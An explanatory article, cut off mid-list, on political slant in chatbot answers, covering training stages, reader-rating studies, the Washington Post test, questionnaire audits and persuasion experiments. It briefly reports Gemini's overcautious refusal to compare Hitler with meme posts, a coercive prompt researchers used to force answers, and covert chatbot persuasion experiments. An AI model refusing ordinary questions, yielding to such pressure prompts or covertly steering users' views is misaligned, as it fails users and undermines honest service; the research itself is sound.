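# Political bias in chatbot answers, and who decides which sources a language model trusts

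## How a chatbot comes to answer a political question

Political bias in chatbots is a tilt in the answers that programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok give to political questions. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from an enormous body of human writing to produce text a small piece at a time. A systematic tilt, in which answers repeatedly lean toward one party, ideology or side of a dispute, is called slant. Many Americans, both Republicans and Democrats, think chatbots lean left. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about how far that is true, where a lean would come from and whether anyone should correct it. Products also differ. In a Washington Post test summarised in *Are AI chatbots politically biased* (Hindi, 2026), ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides.

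A user might ask a chatbot, "Should the electoral college be abolished?" The electoral college is the body of 538 electors that formally chooses the US president. Almost every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state, so a candidate can win the presidency with fewer votes nationwide than the opponent, as happened in 2000 and 2016. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to want to abolish the college. Part of a good answer is factual, and part depends on how much weight a person gives to equal votes versus the standing of the states. Many people, working at different stages from the first training run to the final answer, influence which facts and weights the chatbot presents.

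### How many people ask chatbots about politics

In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Far more adults used ChatGPT (44%) than Gemini (24%), Grok (8%) or Claude (6%). Fewer people use chatbots for news. Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026), also for Pew, reported that 15% of adults got news from them often or sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% did so rarely and 65% never, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Worldwide, weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). It was higher among people very far to the left (16%) and very far to the right (15%).

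Surveys of how many US adults use chatbots for election information range from 8% to 40%, "depending on how you ask", according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election* (2026), a post from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton University. The 8% comes from Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. In mid-October, Pew asked 5,273 adults a narrow question, whether they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. Broader questions produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, roughly 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves some 44% who do so at least now and then. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election* (2026) instead reports on intentions, based on a May poll in which 15% of registered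 voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

Pew Research Center's figures on how many people get news from chatbots depend heavily on how the question is worded. In February 2026, 13% of adults answered yes when asked whether they ever used chatbots to get news. In August, on a scale from "often" to "never", 35% chose an answer other than "never". Growth cannot explain the gap, because the same scale had already produced 25% in 2025. The February question was one item in a list of uses, and Pew put it only to people who had already said they used chatbots. Someone who once asked ChatGPT about a headline can tick "rarely" on a scale but may well answer no to a yes-or-no question.

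These numbers all exclude people who read AI-written text without looking for it. In the February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and in the May poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates.

Jonathan Nagler of New York University analysed two collections of real queries, one from Grok and one from donated ChatGPT conversations, and found that between 5% and 18% were political (Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). Most of the political queries asked for facts, such as the date of an election. Fewer invited a judgement, as the question about the electoral college does.

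### From training text to finished answer

A company first chooses the text its model will learn from. Its data team gathers web pages, books, papers and licensed archives, then discards much of this material, including duplicates, spam and pages that score badly on a quality test. The team also decides how often each kind of text appears in training. Writing on the electoral college includes the Federalist Papers, encyclopaedia entries, law review articles, newspaper columns and many forum arguments. Favouring encyclopaedias over forums therefore changes the mix of arguments about the electoral college, even if nobody on the team considered that topic. Publishers also influence the mix, since they can block the programs that collect their pages or sell access to those pages.

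Training on this text produces the base model, which has learned only to predict text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a document, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, given all the earlier tokens, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. After the words "The electoral college should be", both "abolished" and "preserved" get some probability. Those probabilities depend on the training text and on what comes earlier in the document, so they would shift if the words appeared under the masthead of a conservative magazine. A base model therefore has no single answer to the question of whether to abolish the electoral college. Given only that question, it might continue with an essay for abolition, an essay against it, or more questions in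 the style of a civics exam.

Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. People, or other models, write example answers for the model to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely, often using a reward model that predicts the raters' choices. Suppose one answer only sets out the case on each side, while another ends by recommending abolition. If raters reliably prefer the answer without a recommendation, the chatbot will give such answers more often, both to this question and to similar ones. The company's policy writers draw up the guidelines for this work, but paid raters also apply their own sense of what makes an answer helpful.

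Every conversation in a finished product then opens with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the user. The operator may be the company that made the model or another business that has built a product on it. An instruction to present the main views on contested questions without picking one would steer the electoral college answer, and so would an instruction to be blunt. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) states a policy of keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". A company can pursue such a policy through post-training, the system prompt, or both.

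Users have a good deal of control over the answers they get. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a liberal Democrat, torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary, asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude supplied voter guides and advised a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. The answer had a political slant because the voter had asked for one. Other influences are less deliberate. ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. Even with memory off, a model can often see the user's full name and approximate location, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project.

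Many chatbots also search the web. This is the usual form of retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to read before it answers. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and text from some of them is added to the model's input along with the question. A search for "electoral college pros and cons" will return different pages from a search for "why the electoral college is unfair". Search engines decide the ranking, and publishers decide whether to let the chatbot read their pages. The chatbot company may also choose suppliers of information itself. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI chose Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local election officials, and took live vote counts from the Associated Press. Nobody can supply an official answer on whether the electoral college should exist, so the ordinary search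 ranking matters more for that question.

Readers can check such an answer by following its links, but many don't do so regularly. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

The last part of the system is a set of filters, separate programs that check the user's message and the draft answer and can block or replace either one. The electoral college question would pass almost any filter, but a request for ten thousand messages supporting a Senate candidate might be blocked, since OpenAI forbids using its products for mass campaigning for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A chatbot can also refuse a request, by declining it or steering away from it, because post-training made refusals likely on that subject. It is hard to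 tell from outside whether a filter or post-training caused a refusal.

| Stage | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data teams; publishers that block or license their text | Very little, since companies rarely publish full lists of sources |
| Base model | Engineers, within the limits of the data | The model itself, if the company releases it |
| Post-training | Policy writers, paid raters, researchers | Published guidelines, seldom the ratings |
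| System prompt | The company or business that runs the chatbot | Some published or leaked prompts |
| User's message and memory | Users; designers of the memory feature | Only conversations that users share |
| Retrieval | Search engines, publishers, the chatbot company | Links in the answer, but not the pages that the search passed over |
| Filters | Policy and safety teams | Blocked requests, seldom the rule behind them |

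Researchers often complain about the gaps listed in the right-hand column. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, whom Hindi quotes, argues that decisions made inside companies shape the values in their products, and would like "some clarity" about what those values are. The gaps also limit what outsiders can establish through an audit, in which they put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers. Auditors often send their questions through an API, a connection meant for software developers, because it is cheap and easy to repeat. The Algorithms+Elections Project objects that this route bypasses the instructions, search tools and memory of the product that the public uses. An API audit can still provide evidence about the underlying model, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular voter saw when using the product.

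### Four complaints that are easy to mix up

People who call a chatbot biased may mean different faults. Suppose an answer states that Congress could abolish the electoral college by ordinary law. That is a factual error, which anyone with a reference book can catch, because abolition takes a constitutional amendment that three-quarters of the states must ratify. The error also favours abolition by making it look easy. Kevin Greene of Princeton, whose work Bode and Groome describe, found that most chatbot answers on when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish. A wrong polling date can make someone miss an election, but errors amount to slant only if they repeatedly favour the same side.

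An answer can also contain only true sentences and still lean to one side because of which arguments it includes. An answer about the Electoral College might mention the elections of 2000 and 2016, the way campaigns neglect safe states and the extra weight of a vote in Wyoming, but leave out the arguments that the college makes candidates win across several regions and confines a recount to one or two states. Checking the facts will not reveal this kind of bias. A tester has to judge which arguments belong in a fair answer, and testers do not all agree on that.

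A stated opinion ("Yes, it should go") is far easier to spot than slanted emphasis. It is also uncommon in answers about voting. In the Princeton group's audit of ChatGPT, almost no answers contained an outright voting recommendation, and the slant was mostly in emphasis.

No one can detect unequal refusal from a single answer. If a chatbot writes one user a stirring speech for abolishing the Electoral College but declines to write another user a speech for keeping it, neither user has reason to suspect unequal treatment. Testers find such cases with paired prompts, which are two requests that differ only in the political side they take.

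Fixing one of these faults can leave the others untouched. A web search may well correct the mistake about constitutional law without balancing a lopsided list of arguments. An instruction to withhold opinions removes "Yes, it should go" but leaves the same lopsided list, which now appears more neutral.

### Slant in the text and slant as readers perceive it

All four faults are properties of a text or a set of texts. Perceived slant is slant as readers judge it, and researchers measure it by showing people answers and asking which way the answers lean. Readers can see slant in an answer that has none of the faults, or miss a fault that is there. For example, most Americans tell pollsters that they would prefer a national popular vote. A sentence reporting this is accurate, but a defender of the electoral college may take it as an attempt to persuade. A reader who has never met the argument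 about recounts will not notice its absence, and may find a one-sided answer fair.

Distrust of chatbots is widespread, but it does little to help readers notice omissions. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a US survey from the summer, found that 9% of adults were strongly confident in the reliability of what they get from AI, chatbots or search results, while 49% had little or no confidence. Only 20% thought it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Omissions are harder to check than inaccurate statements because the reader has nothing to look up. Readers' ratings remain the only direct evidence of whether an answer strikes people on both sides as fair, but a company that trained its chatbot on those ratings alone could lower perceived slant by dropping accurate statements that one side dislikes.

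## What readers see when they judge chatbot answers

In 2025, political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of chatbot answers. Their study, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, covered 24 models from eight companies and 30 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. Other researchers had given models political quizzes. The team instead wrote questions that a user might plausibly type, because Hall thought the quizzes were a poor guide to real use, according to Harrison (2025) in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*.

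### From paired answers to a slant score

Respondents compared two answers to the same question without knowing which models had written them, according to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, from the Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs. They therefore couldn't rate Grok higher or lower because Elon Musk owns it. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explained that people said whether one answer was more biased than the other, both were biased, or neither was, and then gave the direction of the bias.

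The respondents made 180,126 judgements, exactly 18 per person and about 250 for each combination of a model and a question. The researchers averaged the judgements into a score for each model, with negative numbers showing a lean toward Democrats. If a judgement of Democratic slant counts as −1, one of Republican slant as +1 and one of no slant as 0, a score of −0.17 means that Democratic judgements outnumbered Republican ones by 17 in every 100 judgements. The same score could come from 17 Democratic judgements and no Republican ones, or from 45 Democratic and 28 Republican, so it shows the net direction but not how much readers disagreed.

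OpenAI's o3 model scored −0.17. Respondents saw its answers as leaning toward Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and as unslanted on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw its answers as leaning toward Democrats on six topics, toward Republicans on three and neither way on 21. When the researchers pooled each company's models, OpenAI's perceived slant was four times Google's. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second-largest perceived slant, although Musk advertises them as unbiased.

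On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw left-leaning slant in nearly all the answers. But ratings also varied by model. Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition on the ground that human life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder. Respondents placed that answer on the left, an answer from Gemini in the neutral range, and one from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right (Hall, 2025, *AI's Political Architecture*).

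### Where Democrats and Republicans agreed

Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw a milder one in models from seven. Harrison also reports that respondents' average scores for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Democrats seeing a slant at seven companies, unless the two results come from different calculations. Either way, respondents saw little slant at Google and DeepSeek.

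The team repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. Every one except Gemini again scored as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok had overtaken OpenAI as the most left-leaning. Republicans again saw the most slant, but even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models that Hall breaks down by party. The overall direction stayed the same, but the order of the companies changed within months, so an old ranking is a poor guide to a current product.

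### What a neutrality instruction changed

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance when answering. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Respondents found these answers less slanted and of higher quality, trusted them more, and said they would be more likely to consider using the model. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

In the late-summer results, people rated answers slanted toward their own party somewhat higher than their opponents rated them. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher marks to answers they considered unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans do not want a chatbot that repeats their politics back to them. However, paid survey respondents were rating answers to questions they had not asked. People who choose a chatbot for daily use may behave differently.

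The instruction worked without any retraining, so much of the perceived slant must depend on things a company can change quickly. It is less clear whether readers were rewarding answers that added missing arguments or answers that merely sounded more balanced because they added phrases about complexity. Hall recognises the danger of overdoing balance, and cites a February 2024 exchange in which Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Musk's meme posts had done society more harm.

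Grimmer also reported that models could follow the instruction but could not predict which answers people would find biased. This is a problem for companies that use models to grade their own political balance.

### Could readers be mistaking facts for slant?

An accurate answer may look biased to someone who rejects the facts in it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not think this explains their results, because their questions are mostly about trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, and because members of both parties and independents saw slant across many topics.

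The agreement between the parties rules out the simplest version of the objection, that Republicans dismiss unwelcome facts as bias, because Democrats have no such motive when an answer suits them. However, a Democrat can recognise that an answer helps Democrats without thinking it unfair. If a chatbot correctly reports that most economists expect tariffs to raise prices, readers from both parties may well mark the answer as leaning toward the party that opposes tariffs. They would be right about the direction, even though nothing is wrong with the answer.

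The claim that the questions are about values is truer of some than of others. Whether a state may ever execute a murderer is mostly a moral question, though the evidence on deterrence matters to many people. Tariffs are largely an empirical question. A better test would include questions with settled answers and check whether readers see slant in correct replies. Hall told Harrison that the team planned to run such a test, and thought that a just-the-facts tone might itself strike people as biased. Until someone runs it, the scores are good evidence of how default answers look to Americans but much weaker evidence that the answers are unfair.

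### The Washington Post's 30-word test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put the same questions to six newer models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). A reporter, rather than a panel of readers, marked by hand the phrases that supported left-leaning or right-leaning positions and recorded whether each answer contained one kind, the other or both. The Post sent its questions through an API, with no personalisation. Its system prompt limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and told the models not to use the first person or a title.

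Schorr's article for the news site Mediaite, *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (2026), lists the shares for all six models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the exact model versions.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
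| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Each percentage is based on 30 answers, so one answer changes it by about three points. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model opposed the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Gemini gave both sides on nearly everything, and was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources.

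The published figures for Arya do not quite match. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises the model as built on conservative principles, yet Schaul writes that it gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one. The shares in the table imply 15 to 1. The Post's chart, which The Decoder reproduces, also shows Arya at 50% left-only, so Schorr copied that figure correctly. The "12 times" may come from the repeated runs that the Post used as a check, though Schaul does not explain it. The difference matters little because Arya gave only one answer with right-leaning arguments alone. If the reporter had counted one more answer as right-only, the ratio would have fallen by about half, while the 50% share would have changed much less.

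Schorr calls Grok and Gemini the most balanced of the six chatbots. Gemini usually gave both sides of a question, while Grok took one side nearly three-quarters of the time, and its left-leaning and right-leaning answers roughly cancelled out over the whole list. Someone who asks Grok a single question is therefore less likely to hear both sides than someone who asks Claude or even Arya. On transgender rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which is also Musk's. The Decoder suspects deliberate tuning on that subject, but one answer that matches Musk's view is weak evidence of that.

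### What the companies disputed, and what the repeats can settle

Google said it could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. After publication, OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings either. An Anthropic spokesperson said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which generally has more room to give context on political subjects. SpaceX (which now owns Grok), DeepSeek and Gab did not respond.

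A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the Post asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sort the results. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stayed relatively stable. The original results therefore did not come from one unusual run, which weakens the suggestion that nobody could reproduce them under the same conditions. The repeats do not address Anthropic's objection, because all five runs had the same 30-word limit. The 98% agreement shows that a model can apply the reporter's idea of left and right, but not that the idea is sound.

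*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, on the forum LessWrong, repeated the Post's experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got similar results, and then removed the constraints step by step. The share of left-only answers from GPT-5.5 fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any system prompt.

The author then dropped questions that pit a common view against a fringe one. Few Republicans favour wars of conquest, for instance, so a model that opposes such wars isn't taking the Democrats' side. On each remaining question, at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to these questions 16% of the time and both sides 81%. For Claude, the left-only share fell from 38% in the replication to 17%, then 9%, then zero.

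The word limit did not account for all of this. The Post's prompt also told the model not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects that the word "essay" made models more likely to argue a single case, although the differences in comparisons that isolate this line were within the margin of error. Schaul reports that Westwood and Hall used the same prompt with a longer length limit in the 2025 study, so their respondents may also have read answers that were more one-sided than a chatbot user would normally see.

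A chatbot can present both sides and still favor the left every time. The LessWrong post therefore used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to look for any preference in the answers to the remaining questions. They found at least some leftward preference in 73% of the answers from GPT-5.5 and 30% of those from Claude. On a separate measure of overall leaning, they placed only 11% of the GPT-5.5 answers solidly on the left. This fits the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, which found slant mostly in emphasis. However, the judges came from the same two companies as the models they were judging, and the 2025 study found that models were poor at predicting what people perceive as biased. Nobody has shown the longer 2026 answers to a large panel of readers.

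The 80% figure describes GPT-5.5 under tight constraints, and a typical ChatGPT user would see far fewer one-sided answers. A milder lean to the left probably remains in normal use, especially in OpenAI's models. People who ask for an answer in a sentence or two may get answers closer to those the Post saw.

### Whether slanted answers change opinions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Washington tested whether political slant in a chatbot's answers affects readers. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and randomly assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They gave the model its slant by adding hidden text to each message. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but not that it might be biased.

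In one task, people gave their opinion of two obscure subjects on a seven-point scale before and after questioning the chatbot. One was a cause that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other was one that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine and began by asking what the subject was.

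The researchers compared each biased chatbot with the neutral one using ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes on an ordered scale. Its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios. On the conservative causes, the coefficient for Democrats who had talked to the conservative chatbot was 0.98, so they had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift toward the conservative side (e^0.98 ≈ 2.7) as Democrats who had talked to the neutral one. The liberal chatbot moved Republicans the other way by a similar amount, with a coefficient of −0.79. On the liberal causes, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, with coefficients of about 1.4, or roughly four times the odds.

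A biased chatbot sometimes had no measurable effect. Republicans' views barely changed when the conservative chatbot praised conservative causes, probably because they already agreed. On the liberal causes, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved people in both parties to the left. That shift may reflect a default slant in GPT-3.5, or people may have become more supportive of a wildlife law once they learned what it was.

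In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version. On average, Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and raised veterans' services by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4, and cut public safety by 6.6. The two chatbots used much the same rhetorical techniques but stressed different considerations, such as security in one and fairness in the other.

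About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot correctly said afterwards that it was biased. Their opinions had shifted about as much as those of people who didn't recognize the bias, though Fisher and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. The researchers also used one old model, measured opinions only minutes later, and gave the chatbot far stronger political instructions than any mainstream product has. The experiment shows that one-sided answers can change people's opinions on unfamiliar subjects, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the effect of the milder slant in an ordinary chatbot.

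Later experiments have confirmed that conversation is persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue with British adults about political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a fixed message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a persuasive chat made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so a test that measures only opinions can miss part of the effect.

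### Eight weeks with a quietly slanted chatbot

In those experiments, researchers paid participants to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and a voice mode, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups kept an unmodified chatbot, and at the end of the eight weeks, people in one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

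The eight weeks of hidden slant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a very small effect, barely distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden slant would have shifted the result by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21 points.

Much of the difference comes from how rarely the subject arose. The slanted chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give it more openings. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Even among people who received the argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical conversation included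 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open debate.

Another test in the same project is more relevant to slanted answers to political questions. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a chatbot about the electoral college and gets a one-sided reply is in a similar position, because the conversation is already about the subject and only the emphasis varies. In this test too, the researchers chose the slant and wrote it into the instructions. A direct test of default slant would compare the opinions of people after they had used one of two ordinary products, or the same product with or without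 a neutrality instruction.

Hidden slant also hurt the chatbot's reputation. People in the slanted group rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than people with the unmodified version, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Perceived slant can also reduce persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party, and the conversation was 28% less persuasive for them. They argued back more and were less receptive. Because participants were randomly assigned to read the warning, this is better evidence than Fisher and colleagues' comparison between people who noticed bias and people who did not. However, ChatGPT was correcting false beliefs, so people who read the warning kept more of their mistaken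 beliefs.

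## Political questionnaires, and how the answers change with the person asking

Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from questionnaires written for people. An auditor shows a model a political statement and a list of possible answers, tells it to choose one, and scores the choice. This costs less than paying thousands of readers to rate answers, and is easy to repeat on each new model. But a questionnaire only shows which option a model picks when it has to choose, and it might write something quite different to a user.

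### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test, a free online quiz from 2001, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website converts their choices into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. It does not publish the weights behind the scores, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither.

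Auditors also borrow questions from Pew Research Center. Its Political Typology quiz sorts Americans into nine groups, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. Its American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who regularly answer surveys, provides more than a thousand opinion questions along with the answers Democrats and Republicans gave. An auditor can check whose answers the model's choices resemble without having to decide which option counts as left-wing.

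### Measuring the distance to each party

The usual measure of resemblance between a model's answers and a group's is the normalised Wasserstein distance, which works for questions whose options have an order. It is the smallest total movement needed to make the model's distribution of answers match the group's, divided by the largest that could ever be needed. Each movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps between the options. Identical distributions have a distance of 0. If the model always picks the first option and everyone in the group picks the last, the distance is 1.

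For four options, the calculation uses running totals:

distance = (|M₁ − P₁| + |M₂ − P₂| + |M₃ − P₃|) / 3

Here M₁ is the share of the model's answers on option 1, M₂ the share on options 1 and 2 together, and M₃ the share on options 1 to 3. P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the corresponding shares for a party's supporters.

In an invented example, the model always picks option 2 of four, so its running totals over the first three options are 0, 1 and 1. Democrats split 40/40/10/10 across the four options, which gives totals of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. These differ from the model's totals by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.23. Republicans split 10/20/30/40, with totals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their differences from the model add up to 1.2, for a distance of 0.40. The model is therefore closer to the Democrats on this question.

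| The model always picks | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Option 2 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Option 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Option 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

Democrats disagree among themselves, so no single answer has a distance of zero from them, and option 2 is the closest the model can get. Moving left to option 1 would take it further away. If it moves one step to the right instead, it becomes closer to Republicans. Auditors often report the share of questions on which a model is closer to one party, and in that measure a narrow gap counts the same as a wide one.

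### How wording and format move the score

In an early critique, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, 10 of which forced the model to choose an option. When they removed the instruction to choose, four of the ten models they tested, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT models, never gave a usable answer. The most compliant model gave one about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of the unusable answers, 63% presented arguments for both sides. One of the instructions they tried for forcing an answer said that the user would lose their job and a grandmother would die if the model didn't choose.

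Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale under one wording, and −3.2 and −4.4 under another that meant the same thing. That difference is larger than the one between the Compass website's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under some wordings and disagreed under others. But both models in this experiment stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings, so the critique undermined precise scores and rankings more than the general direction of the results.

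The models in that study are now very old, but newer ones have the same problem. Debevc and colleagues gave the test in 14 languages to eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other details. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instructions and the choice of answer labels also affected the scores. Larger models still scored mostly on the libertarian left.

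The order of the answer options can make a model appear to have an ideology. A model that always picks the first option in the usual order, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social one, so it looks authoritarian even if it hasn't processed the statements. To prevent this, Debevc and colleagues also reversed the options and their labels and averaged the results, so that the effect of such response patterns cancels out.

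A score near zero is ambiguous because it can come from moderate answers or random ones. The smallest Gemma model scored near zero, and its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction 50% of the time, as chance would produce. The largest Gemma model's answers pointed that way on 71% of economic statements and 70% of social ones. When the researchers told the largest model to answer as a centrist, it chose "strongly" on only 21% of economic statements, down from 61%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left. The instruction had mostly made the answers milder. Neutrality instructions raise a similar doubt, since they may add a balanced tone without changing the substance.

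Another problem is the quality of the statements. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that nobody has documented how the Political Compass Test was developed, and that it includes loaded statements and irrelevant ones, such as a claim about astrology. They compared it with items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. For each model, they took the share of right-wing statements it agreed with and subtracted the share it disagreed with. They did the same for left-wing statements, subtracted that result from the first, and halved the difference. The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with both a statement and its political opposite scores zero.

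Across 11 models, 30 ways of asking and 88,110 responses, models trained to follow instructions leaned left on both sets of statements, but the Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some of them, including GPT-3.5. A likely reason is that it contains extreme statements, such as the claim that "our race" has many superior qualities. Most conservatives would also reject that claim, but rejecting it moves a model's score away from the authoritarian side.

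### Audits based on votes and on free text

Parliamentary records provide many more political questions, along with members' votes on them. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. They removed the introductory arguments from each motion, leaving only the proposed action. In all three countries, the models voted most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with conservative and far-right ones. Rewording the request changed individual votes, especially in small models, but not this overall pattern.

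This method avoids hand-picked statements, but a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, whatever the motions contain. Chen and colleagues also ran a test less exposed to this problem, in which they kept the motion the same and changed only the party credited with it. Support usually fell when the named party was on the right. GPT-4o mini showed this strongly in all three countries. But most of the models were small, and none was recent.

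All of these methods restrict the model to a fixed set of answers. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, also examined what models write at length, and combined four measures:

- **Vocabulary.** Rozado compiled 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress ("gun violence") and 1,000 typical of Republicans ("balanced budget"), then compared how often models used each set.
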